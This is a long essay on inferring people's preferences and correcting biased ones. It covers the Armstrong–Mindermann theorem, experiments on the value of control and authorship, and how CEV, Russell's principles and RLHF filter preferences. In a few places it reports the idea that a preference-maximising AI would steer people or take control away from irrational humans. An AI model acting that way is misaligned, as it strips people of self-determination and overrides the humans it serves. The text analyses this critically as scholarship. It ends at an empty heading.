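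Infante and colleagues make a more general objection. They argue that purification pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, which gives the agent bad information and carries out its decisions badly. They say nobody has explained how this inner agent reasons, or shown that its reasoning would produce a complete and consistent set of preferences. In their example, a man called Joe picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. If Joe had perfect memory, intelligence and self-control, and knew every fact, but was otherwise unchanged, he would know what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He might still find that neither was better for him overall, and he would break no rule of reasoning by taking whichever was in front. If so, Joe has no hidden preference for the cafeteria to discover.

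A defender could identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists contrast with fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later, probably to support automatic thinking, and that we can't assume it would produce consistent preferences by itself.

The objection is weaker against Hausman's own position. He thinks preferences are usually good evidence of a person's well-being but don't constitute it, so he can say that removing distortions improves the evidence. In *On the Econ within* (2016), their reply to his comments, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. But his position requires a standard of well-being other than preference, which a preference utilitarian doesn't have.

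*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a defence that needs no inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Someone's attitudes can clash without there being a better reasoner inside her. This answers the complaint about psychology, and it explains why something is wrong when a student values a mug at $3.12 in one situation and $7.12 in another. It doesn't tell us which price to correct, because her attitudes would fit together equally well if she used either price in both situations.

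### Every reward fits every behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem when they teach machines what people want. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and infers a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this work to economists' models for inferring preferences from choices, and mentions its success in predicting drivers' movements for self-driving cars. These programs usually assume that people act optimally apart from random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so a program would have to infer both what they want and how they go wrong.

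Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether any program could do that from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner is whatever turns wants into actions, including all the person's biases. Together they must produce the person's policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible situation:

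p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows a person's full policy π, so watching her for longer would add nothing. They then prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the reward and always output π. Anything a person does is therefore compatible with any set of wants, if she is irrational in the right way.

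That result alone isn't very worrying, because many theories fit any set of data and scientists ordinarily prefer the simpler ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. More surprisingly, Armstrong and Mindermann claim that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that would generate both, and three absurd pairs are among the simplest.

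| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing possible |

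Each of these needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account of her would also have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, which makes it longer. Even if the observer somehow had the sensible account, a version with everything reversed would be about equally simple. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward as p would treat its opposite. Then

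(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

and a perfect planner pursuing one set of goals behaves exactly like a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite goals. The second program is longer than the first only by a couple of minus signs.

The claims about simplicity are less certain than the one-line proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, which is fair but imprecise. They conjecture that sensible accounts are complicated, and give informal arguments for this. For example, people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Centuries of attempts have failed to find a simple rule that reproduces such judgements, which Armstrong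 and Mindermann take as further evidence that there isn't one.

### Paying to keep a decision

Suppose Nadia has savings to invest for a year. An adviser would invest them for free, with an average return of £600. Her own choices would return £500 on average, and she would have to pay £50 to keep the decision. She pays it. An observer who knows these figures wants to know whether she is biased, but her choice has several possible explanations.

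| Account of Nadia | Value of keeping the decision | Value of leaving it to the adviser | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values deciding at £200 and judges her skill correctly | 450 + 200 = 650 | 600 | The higher |
| Cares only about money and overrates her own earnings by £200 | 700 − 50 = 650 | 600 | The higher |
| Dislikes money and deciding, and always picks what she likes least | −650 | −600 | The lower |

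All three accounts predict that she will pay any fee below £100 and refuse any fee above it. If the adviser improves and earns £650, all three predict that her limit will fall to £50. Changing the prices can't show which account is right, because each includes the same £200, either in what she wants or in what she believes.

The accounts differ on what would be good for Nadia. If she values deciding at £200, taking the decision away leaves her worse off by the equivalent of £50. If she merely overrates herself, it leaves her £150 better off. If both are partly true, taking the decision away benefits her only if deciding is worth less than £150 to her, so an observer needs to know how much of the £200 reflects the value she places on deciding and how much reflects overconfidence. A program that assumes only random errors would infer from her repeated payments that she likes deciding. An economist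 with Hausman's list of flaws might well attribute them to overconfidence.

Nothing in Nadia's behaviour rules out the perverse account. We reject it because we already believe that people generally like money and don't always do what they like least.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet when she could fold. She may want to win and think, from the cards, that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want him to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and think from his confident manner that he has the stronger one. We could tell which if we could look inside her head and see whether she was estimating the cards or reading Bob. Similarly, it would help to find Nadia predicting earnings of £700. But we would need to know that some pattern in her brain was a prediction about earnings, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this is itself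 a hard problem.

They also draw an uncomfortable conclusion about machines that serve people's preferences. If a person doesn't pursue her own reward perfectly, a machine that maximises it will generally do better by steering her than by leaving her alone. Such a machine, they write, "would take control away from an irrational human". They add in a footnote that their formal model doesn't yet capture self-determination or mental integrity. If Nadia values deciding for herself, the omission matters a great deal, because the machine would take that away from her.

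### What an observer has to assume

The theorem rules out finding Nadia's bias by watching her longer or by choosing the simplest explanation. It doesn't show that she has no real motive, or that every account of her is equally believable. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think that a few of them, combined with enough data, might be sufficient.

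One way to test Nadia is to show her the record of her own earnings, much as Brandt would. If she stops paying, she was probably overrating herself, and if she carries on, she probably likes to decide. Experimenters who study the value of deciding also check what people believe about their own skill. This is a good test if Nadia believes the record and acts on that belief. But if she is overconfident, she may dismiss a bad year as bad luck and keep paying, just as someone who enjoys deciding would.

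Recent work has tried to model such biases one at a time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), which is about training AI systems on people's judgements, mentions a method that infers both what someone wants and their mistaken beliefs about how the world works. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, asked when an observer could detect that a user misperceives results. Imagine a restaurant that serves a good dinner on half of all evenings, and a diner who remembers every good dinner correctly but remembers 40 per cent of the bad ones as good. His apparent rate of good dinners is

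0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7

and he will behave exactly like a diner with an accurate memory whose restaurant is good 70 per cent of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess between the two. The observer of Nadia is better off, since he knows her actual earnings, but that still doesn't tell him whether she wants anything besides money.

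The observer can learn more by interfering. Biechy and colleagues consider confirmation bias, in which people discount bad news more heavily the more confident they are. If the observer makes a confident user's favoured option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will give it up, while a biased one will explain the failures away and persist. They prove that a long enough run of failures separates the two with as small an error as the observer likes. The test can't detect some fixed misperceptions, such as that of a user who sometimes misses good results but always recognises bad ones, because he sees the failures just as an unbiased user would. The proof also assumes that users want only good results, so a woman who kept eating at a restaurant through ten terrible dinners because her sister owned it would count as biased.

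Assumptions about how people err can also determine how strong their preferences seem. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, studied someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a film viewer trying out genres. If all we assume is that her choices improve until her average loss approaches zero, an observer can learn which option is best for her, but no method is guaranteed to find out by how much. The observer can recover that too if she chooses at random in a particular way, with odds that rise with how much she thinks she will like each option. Suppose that she picks thrillers three times as often as comedies. The difference in how much she likes them is then

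(ln 3) / β ≈ 1.1 / β

where β measures how closely her choices follow her likings. If the observer sets β at 2, the difference is about 0.55, and if he sets it at 0.5, the difference is 2.2. He has made her preference four times as strong by assuming that she is more careless. Anyone who adds up preferences by strength, or discounts them by a fraction, depends on figures like these.

Sometimes an observer can tell a bias from a preference by asking. When a person shows a robot how to do a task, her demonstration doesn't reveal whether she ignored some aspect of it on purpose or just wasn't thinking about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot explains which aspects are unclear so that she can give further demonstrations. This works because she has no reason to mislead the robot and knows what she wants once she thinks about it.

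Nadia's own explanation may be worse evidence. She may say she pays because she likes to run her own affairs, but an overconfident person might say the same, since people tend to overlook their own biases. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions. In their framework, her answer is just more behaviour to explain. An observer who believes it assumes that people usually know their own motives, and one who doesn't assumes that a costly choice is probably a mistake.

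Neither assumption is foolish, and the second would be true of many people who pay to pick their own shares. But an official who relies on it has to defend it as a judgement about what people are like and what is worth paying for. Nadia can argue with that judgement more easily than with a claim that he has measured her bias at £200.

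## Does the wish for human authorship come from pride or bias?

Nadia may have paid to keep her decision because she liked deciding or because she overrated her own skill. People who want humanity to make its own future may have even more mixed motives. Some expect that rule by an AI would turn out worse. Some want a say in what happens to them. Some are proud of humanity or favour their own kind, and some think an achievement is worth more because people made it. Expecting AI rule to turn out worse isn't strictly part of the wish for human authorship, but people who say that humans should stay in charge rarely separate these reasons, so an AI that discounted what they say would discount all of them together.

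Each reason could be biased in a different way. The expectation could be false, and the pride could be favouritism. Any of the reasons could also have an evolved or emotional cause, but that alone is weak grounds for discounting it.

### Expecting machines to do worse

People misjudge machines in both directions. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI*, cite evidence that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both fail in equivalent ways. Equivalent failures are equally good evidence, so people who react like this will tend to be too pessimistic about the algorithm. They also mention studies in Asian countries that found people overestimating what AI can do. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026), users may take a language model's advice as neutral information when it carries values from its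 training.

Correcting these errors wouldn't make caution unreasonable. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) notes that people sensibly leave their investments to an adviser who charges more than they would like, because the adviser's skill outweighs the conflict of interest. The paper argues that letting an AI handle particular kinds of problems can be rational for the same reason, even if its values differ somewhat from ours.

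Some invented figures show why the argument is harder to extend to everything at once. Suppose a decision is worth 100 if it turns out as you would want and nothing otherwise, and you get 60 per cent of such decisions right. An AI achieves what it aims at 90 per cent of the time, and its aims match yours in eight decisions out of ten. Leaving decisions to the AI is then worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72

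on average, against 60 if you decide. But if one decision in a hundred also leads to a loss of 2,000 that nobody can undo, the average falls to 72 − 20 = 52, and you should keep the decisions. Someone who had watched the AI make fifty decisions would have a 60 per cent chance of seeing no such loss, even though the risk was there all along.

For a single task, such as reading X-rays, researchers can compare people's expectations of AI with its results, and they have found both overestimates and underestimates. Nobody can do that yet for governing humanity, because no AI has governed anything comparable. So the forecast that AI rule would be worse may be biased, but it can't yet be tested.

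### Wanting a say

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, tested whether people value the right to decide for its own sake. Economists had usually assumed that people value it only for what it gets them. In the experiment, one player, the principal, starts with the right to choose between two projects. One project is usually better for her and the other for her partner, the agent. Whoever chooses also sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and pays for that effort. Success doesn't depend on skill, so players can't overrate their own. The principal names the lowest effort at which she would hand the choice to the agent, and he decides if he is willing to put in at least that much.

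In one of the games, a successful project pays the principal 180 points if it is hers and 140 if it is the agent's, and a failed one pays her 100. An effort of e costs e²/100 points. Her average earnings are therefore

100 + 0.8e − e²/100 if she keeps the choice and puts in effort e

100 + 0.4m if she hands it over and the agent puts in effort m

The principal's best effort is 40, which earns her 116. She earns the same if the agent's effort is 40, so if she wants only money and doesn't mind risk, she should demand exactly 40 from the agent. A principal who demands 90 will refuse gambles worth almost 136 to keep one worth 116, so she is willing to forgo about 17 per cent more money to make the decision herself.

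Real principals may dislike risk or care what the agent earns. To allow for this, the experimenters later offered each principal the same two gambles with nobody to delegate to, and asked for the smallest certain payment she would accept instead of each. A principal who cared only about the payoffs would value the gambles equally, because she had set her minimum at the point where she didn't mind who chose. But principals valued the gamble from delegating 16.7 per cent more than the gamble from keeping control, so control itself must have been worth something to them. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 principals and found a difference of 17.0 per cent.

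The motive seems to be self-reliance rather than a taste for power. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) reports experiments in France and Japan that compared three possible motives: independence from others, power and self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, and self-reliance was the only significant motive.

Some of the premium may still be a mistake. In another game, the principal's best effort is 60 but she should demand only 40 from the agent. If she thinks it fair that he work as hard as she would have, she will demand 60 and seem to value control at about 13 per cent, though she has only used a poor rule of thumb. Buffat and colleagues also tested 30 two-person teams who could chat and had to agree on every decision. On average, the teams valued control at 17.6 per cent, much like individuals. But the figure was 8.6 per cent for the 21 teams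 whose members were both content with how they had decided, and 38.7 per cent for the nine in which somebody felt excluded or gave up. The contented teams also discussed their proposals more. Perhaps the discussion corrected a rule of thumb, in which case about half the value individuals seem to place on control is error. Or perhaps people who share a decision amicably care less about who makes it. Nine discontented teams, classified after the fact, are too few to show which explanation is right.

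### Liking control and overrating oneself

Nadia's observer never learned what she expected to earn, but Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, asked participants for their expectations before offering them a choice. Students at the University of Delaware previewed quiz questions and estimated the chance that they would answer their own correctly, and the chance that a partner would answer his. They then repeatedly chose between two bets with the same prize, one on their own answer and one on the partner's. By their own estimates, they would have made the most money by betting on themselves 56.4 per cent of the time. They did so 64.9 per cent of the time, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

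These students were also overconfident. In a working paper, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) calculate that people with accurate beliefs would have backed themselves only half the time. But overconfidence had already raised the estimates behind the 56.4 per cent figure, so it can't explain why the students backed themselves more often than that. Owens and colleagues conclude that researchers who infer beliefs from choices tend to exaggerate overconfidence, because they mistake some of people's liking for control for overconfidence. They add that, as in Nadia's case, money spent on control may not leave a person worse off in the way that money lost through a false belief does.

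Many people have no liking for control. In the working paper, the most common premium for keeping control was zero. A little over a quarter of participants paid something to keep it, and some preferred to avoid it.

Psychologists used to have a stronger reason to call the wish for control a bias. In 1975 Ellen Langer reported that people who picked their own lottery ticket wanted an average of $8.67 to sell it, while people who were handed one wanted $1.96. The tickets had the same chance of winning, so many psychologists concluded that choosing gives people an illusion of control over luck. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, say they expected the effect to be robust, but they failed to find it in 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one experiment, people either chose a number from one to six or received one at random,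 then could bet up to 50 cents that a computer would draw it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average.

Klusowski and colleagues suggest other explanations of Langer's result. People may have preferred the football player or symbol on the ticket they picked, or expected to feel worse if they sold it and it won. The choice may also have revealed an irrational belief without causing it, because some people may already have had a hunch that one ticket was luckier. Given a choice, they would take that ticket and report good chances, whereas most of those given a ticket at random wouldn't get the one they think is lucky.

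Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*, repeated the last of the 17 experiments with 3,064 people. They told participants that one of three boxes held a dollar and that each was equally likely to hold it. Of those who chose a box, 22.0 per cent then rated the boxes' chances as unequal, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who received one at random. General superstition, such as faith in horoscopes, predicted the mistake much better than choosing a box did.

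So choosing a lottery ticket made people want to keep it without making them think it more likely to win. This weakens the case for filtering out the wish for a say as the product of a false belief. The best-known evidence that people have this belief has not held up, while experimenters have reproduced in several countries the finding that people pay extra for control. Overconfidence may add to what they pay, but the wish itself has not been shown to be a bias.

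A small amount of control may be enough to satisfy the wish for human authorship. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes earlier research in which people refused to use algorithms that predicted far better than they did, unless they could slightly alter the predictions. If a small adjustment is enough, people may care more about having taken part than about determining the result. But *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that a person who merely approves a machine's proposals quickly doesn't have meaningful control. Someone who mistook that approval for a real say would think they were still in charge when they weren't, which is an error in the opposite direction from pride.

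Having a say may also be good for people in ways they don't anticipate. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), a review of workplace research, cites a study of factories using AI. Workers' sense that they could influence the decisions made with it was the best single predictor of their psychological and social wellbeing. The study shows only an association, and contented workers may be more likely to feel influential. But if having influence does improve wellbeing, an AI that overrode people's wish for a say to make them happier would remove one source of their happiness.

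### Valuing what people have made

The evidence of distortion is stronger when people judge their own work. *IKEA Effect*, by Norton, Mochon and Ariely, reports four studies in which people assembled IKEA boxes, folded origami or built Lego sets, and valued their amateurish results about as highly as experts' work. In one of the studies, which had 52 participants, people who had built their own box bid 63 per cent more for it than others bid for an identical ready-made one, according to Coglode's *We’ll pay disproportionately more for something we’ve helped create*. The effect disappeared when people failed to finish the job or took apart what they had built.

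Caring more about a box because you built it isn't an error. But Norton and colleagues also found that the makers expected other people to value their work as highly as they did. That belief was false, and the makers could find this out by trying to sell their origami. Businesses have noticed how much people value their own labour. *The truth about the IKEA effect* (Assadi, 2014) mentions restaurants where customers cook their own food and fields where they harvest their own vegetables. Those customers may overrate their cooking, but they may also be paying because they enjoy the activity.

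The same distinction applies to work that other people have made. Suppose readers give a poem a higher mark when they think a person wrote it. This is a mistake if they are marking its rhythm, because the words are the same, but not if they are marking what the poet accomplished. Similarly, finishing a marathon course quickly is less impressive on a motorcycle than on foot. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite a review which found that people favour human involvement even without evidence that it improves results. Some of these people may wrongly assume that the result is better, while others may care who produced it.

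Experiments on the IKEA effect show that people overestimate how good their own work looks to others, and an AI could reasonably correct a claim that human-made things are always better made. But someone who says that a cathedral matters partly because people built it isn't making a claim about the quality of the stonework, so experiments on quality can't show that this view is biased. The experiments also concern objects that the participants made themselves. Almost nobody who admires humanity's achievements contributed to more than a few of them, so the IKEA effect could explain this admiration only if people regard the achievements of their whole species as their own.

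### Pride and favouring one's own kind

That supposition is more or less what critics mean by pride. Some pride includes a false belief that evidence could correct, such as the belief that no other mind could govern as wisely as humans do. Pride may also be simple favouritism towards humans, which needn't involve any factual mistake. The objection to favouritism, as with the scholarship and the orphan, would be that it takes something from outsiders, but it isn't obvious who the outsiders are when humans make their own future. They might include animals, or AI systems if they turn out to have interests of their own. People whom an AI would have made healthier also lose something, but they are human, so favouritism towards humans can't be what wrongs them.

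In the review that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite, people are most averse to algorithms when the human alternative is an expert or someone socially close to them. Preferring an expert may just be a sensible guess about quality. Preferring someone close looks more like favouritism, although people also tend to know more about those close to them and have better reason to trust them.

Surveys could separate pride from the other reasons by asking people to imagine cases in which the results would be just as good whoever decided. For each reason, the table shows how a person should respond if they accepted that premise and had no other reason.

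| Reason | An AI decides for humanity | A few wise people decide for everyone else | An AI decides for another intelligent species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects AI rule to go worse | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wants a say | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| Is proud of humanity or favours it | Objects | Accepts | Accepts |
| Values what people make for themselves | Objects | Accepts | Objects |

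Someone who objects to the AI deciding humanity's future but would happily live under a human committee that never consulted her doesn't mainly want a say herself. If she would be just as sorry to see a distant species have its future decided for it, she isn't favouring humans. She thinks any creatures that can make their own history should do so. That view is impartial, though it may be wrong in other ways.

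Researchers who recently surveyed people about AI asked a different question. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who described in a few sentences how an AI language model should always behave. Truthfulness came up in 49 per cent of the answers. No other single value the researchers looked for, including obedience, came up in as many as a quarter. But the question was about how an assistant should behave, so people may have had strong views about who should govern humanity and no reason to mention them.

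Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, compared how 376 people and 75 language models ranked six priorities for a well-functioning AI, including performance, social good and the AI's own agency. Both groups ranked agency low. This suggests that people don't much want AI systems to act on their own account, but they could hold that view out of pride, a wish to keep a say or a fear of accidents. The models' agreement adds little evidence, because developers train them on people's writing and ratings. The rankings therefore don't show whether the wish for human authorship comes from pride, though pride may well play a large part in it.

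### From a laboratory to the whole future

The experiments on control involved small sums. Participants in Cologne earned an average of €25, and although doubling the payoffs in half the games didn't change the main results, the stakes were still far smaller than those for a civilisation. If the premium stayed at 17 per cent whatever the stakes, people would accept a substantially poorer future than an AI could give them in order to decide for themselves. But the premium could shrink if keeping control meant more deaths, or grow when the decision concerns how everyone will live.

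The number of people deciding matters even more. A principal who keeps her right to choose decides alone, but if eight billion people governed themselves with equal votes, each would have almost no influence on the result. Someone who cared only about personal control would lose very little of it if an AI took over. People who hold the wish strongly must therefore care about something these experiments didn't measure, such as belonging to a group that decides for itself. Buffat's experiment with teams comes closest to measuring this, but each team had only two members, and either could veto any decision. A citizen on the losing side of a vote has no veto, and may feel much like the team members who gave up.

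The experiments also made delegation temporary. A principal who handed over one choice had the right to make the next one, and she could refuse an agent who offered too little effort. Someone who would pay nothing to choose between two projects in a laboratory might still pay a great deal to stop an AI from permanently deciding humanity's future, because she could not change her mind afterward.

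## What do proposed alignment targets do with bad or biased preferences?

How an AI treated this mixture of forecasts, pride and liking for control would depend on its alignment target, meaning what its designers want it to pursue or respect. Some designers would openly correct or remove certain preferences. Others aim only to learn what people want, but the way they collect and combine people's judgements still filters preferences.

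### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent AI should do if its builders could give it any goal. He gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. The AI would work out the volitions of all living people and act where they agree. Yudkowsky describes the result as what we would wish for if we had more knowledge, could think faster, were more like the people we would like to be, and had grown up further together.

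Knowing more corrects errors of fact such as Fred's. Thinking faster corrects bad plans. For example, someone who wants to use an elaborate system of ropes and sticks to reach a banana would see a simpler way after another week's thought. Up to this point, the AI would be looking for something like Harsanyi's true preferences.

If we were more the people we wish we were, our motives would change as well. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified at his plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Like Goodin, he justifies the exclusion by the person's own values. Before the AI works out what Fred wants, Yudkowsky also wants it to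 check whether Fred would want a given desire to count.

The condition about growing up together means the AI models how people would influence one another, instead of what each would conclude alone. Yudkowsky hoped this would include the social forces that make people kinder.

None of these conditions excludes wishes just because they are malicious. Yudkowsky expected most malicious wishes to fade. He considered having the AI extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred, but decided it should instead extrapolate people's own ability to judge that compassion is better. A settled bigot is a problem for this approach, because his contempt will fade only if living and arguing with other people would change him.

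Yudkowsky also expected hatreds to cancel out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, whereas people who love everyone, as Gandhi did, all want the same thing. To simplify, suppose that the AI just counts heads, and that two groups of 100 each wish themselves well and the other group ill, while ten outsiders wish everybody well. The wishes about either group then come to

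100 − 100 + 10 = 10

and the ten outsiders decide the matter. But if 10,000 people hate a group of 20, the wishes about the smaller group come to

20 − 10,000 + 10 = −9,970

Hatreds cancel out only between groups of similar size, which is also where Goodin's mutual forbearance works.

Yudkowsky thought a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might counter a slight and muddled one held by 60 per cent, and that the AI should need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Such rules would help a small group that strongly objected to being expelled, but elsewhere in the essay he doubted that they belonged in the AI's starting design. He also accepted that most people might turn out to be selfish or cruel even after extrapolation. If only a fifth of humanity cared about being nice, the rest might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings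 and torture them, or to deprive the kind fifth of any further say.

Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" but still refused to build rights into the design. He considered what he would advise terrorists who were building such an AI and didn't want to ruin the future. He would want them to leave out their own morality, so he thought he should leave out his. He also guessed that if he listed ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

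Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off, but could not steer it. If the programmers couldn't accept the outcome, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, but he would allow them only three tries. Choosing freely among three outcomes would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, where one bit is a choice between two options. The Last Judge is a crude output filter because it can only accept or reject the whole future at once.

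Yudkowsky doesn't count a preference's origin against it. He says everything people value has a physical explanation in their brains, and that explaining why someone values a thing doesn't make it less valuable. An evolved or emotional cause matters only if people would disown the preference after learning about that cause.

Yudkowsky was stricter about what one human may do to another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thought a friend should accept his decision, because people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to run other people's lives for their own good. He thought different precautions apply to a powerful AI. It might well extrapolate better than a friend, but Fred would be no better able to check the result.

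One of Yudkowsky's aims, to "keep humankind ultimately in charge of its own destiny", is close to the wish for human authorship. He thought his design achieved this because people's present decisions have some weight in their volitions. That weight would grow as people became wiser, until they could settle matters by voting directly. Until then, if your future self would predictably be horrified by your decision, your future self may prevail.

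Samantha Atkins, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, objected that the AI would still be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted only to give humanity a breathing space to grow up, and that the people who built the AI would have intended the rescue. In a mailing-list post, he added that humanity's collective volition is "not an external thing" for the AI to satisfy, because the same volition would determine what the AI's code should be. If people's extrapolated wishes opposed having such an AI, it would replace itself or shut down. But he included no rule to keep humans in charge if their extrapolated selves preferred something else.

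### Russell's three principles

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for designing AI, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

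These principles make no exception for cruelty, although *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that Russell himself lists antisocial preferences among the difficulties of his approach. On sadism, he draws on Harsanyi's argument from goodwill. He discusses envy and pride separately. They can affect a sum of preferences in much the same way as malice, but people who feel them need not wish anyone harm. Suppose that a proud woman cares about her own well-being a and also about how far it exceeds her neighbour's well-being b. If p measures her pride, her utility is

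U = a + p(a − b) = (1 + p)a − pb

A malicious man who simply dislikes his neighbour, with strength m, has the utility

U = a − mb

If p and m are both 0.5, each of them gains half a unit whenever the neighbour loses one. A filter that removes every benefit from other people's losses would treat them alike. A filter that removes only ill will would leave her pride in, since she may wish her neighbour nothing worse than second place. Deleting the last term from both formulas doesn't make them equal either, because she is left with 1.5a and he with a. Her well-being would then count one and a half times as much as his because she is proud. (This is pride in doing better than another person. Pride in humanity would need a different formula.)

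Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes envy but not pride, so a designer who adopts the list still has to decide about pride. Such decisions are awkward for Russell, because telling a machine to ignore sadism gives it at least one value. According to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he thinks trying to give machines values and ethics would be a dangerous folly, and says nobody he knows in the field expects to put one universal set of human values into a machine. The machine also has to recognise sadism from people's behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish what anyone wants.

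### Filters in training on human judgements

Training language models on raters' choices between pairs of answers doesn't extrapolate anybody's wishes. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out that the results depend on who the raters are, what criteria they use, how developers combine their judgements, and how those judgements relate to what the raters actually prefer.

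Choosing raters excludes almost everyone's preferences before any rating begins. Conitzer and colleagues report that researchers have recruited raters through crowdwork sites and contractors such as Mechanical Turk, Upwork and Scale AI. They suggest instead choosing a group that represents everyone the system will affect, perhaps with the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting the people affected vote for representatives. Small children and animals might need others to speak for them.

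Hiring more raters doesn't correct a skewed pool. Suppose 30 per cent of the public would find an answer offensive, but only 10 per cent of the people who sign up as raters would. A hundred raters will put the figure at about 10 per cent, give or take 3 points. Ten thousand will narrow the margin to 0.3 points, but around the same wrong figure. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) lists several other errors that persist in large data sets, including people's tendencies to agree with whatever they are asked and to pick the first or last item on a list.

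Developers also tell raters what to judge, usually which answer is more helpful or less harmful. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that the replies are therefore judgements about a standard, not reports of what the raters themselves want. The instructions thus act as an input filter, because a rater who would enjoy a cruel joke should still mark it as harmful if asked about harm. But the filter depends on how well raters apply it. If most of them don't notice that an image or phrase demeans a minority, the model learns that it is acceptable.

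Developers could also remove some judgements afterwards. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests filtering out human feedback that could train an AI to be spiteful. It warns that an AI without spite might be easier for others to exploit, but says this isn't a sufficient reason to reject the idea.

The last filter is the scoring function. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers who fit one score to everyone's judgements treat disagreement as noise around a single right answer. Under idealised conditions, the scores rank answers as a Borda count would, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. This may reduce the influence of divisive prejudices, but it also reduces the influence of views that are true but unpopular.

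Many developers first reduce the raters' judgements on each pair of answers to the majority's choice. If 55 per cent prefer one answer and 45 per cent the other, the training data record only that the first one won. This discards the minority's preference in that comparison, whether those raters are bigots or the targets of bigotry.

The choice of voting rule can determine the result even when no one's judgement is discarded. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which could also be 23 raters and three answers. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

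| Rule | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Gives two points for a first place and one for a second | C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A |
| Instant runoff | Drops the option with the fewest first places, then compares the rest | C drops out with 6, and A beats B by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | Compares options two at a time and, if the results form a circle, ignores the narrowest | B wins, because A's 12 to 11 victory over B is ignored |

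Training can then magnify small differences in the scores. In the idealised model that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^(βr)

where r is the answer's score and β measures how hard developers push the model towards high scores. If two answers differ by 0.1, the better one gains on the other by a factor of about 1.6 when β is 5 and about 7.4 when β is 20.

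### Written principles

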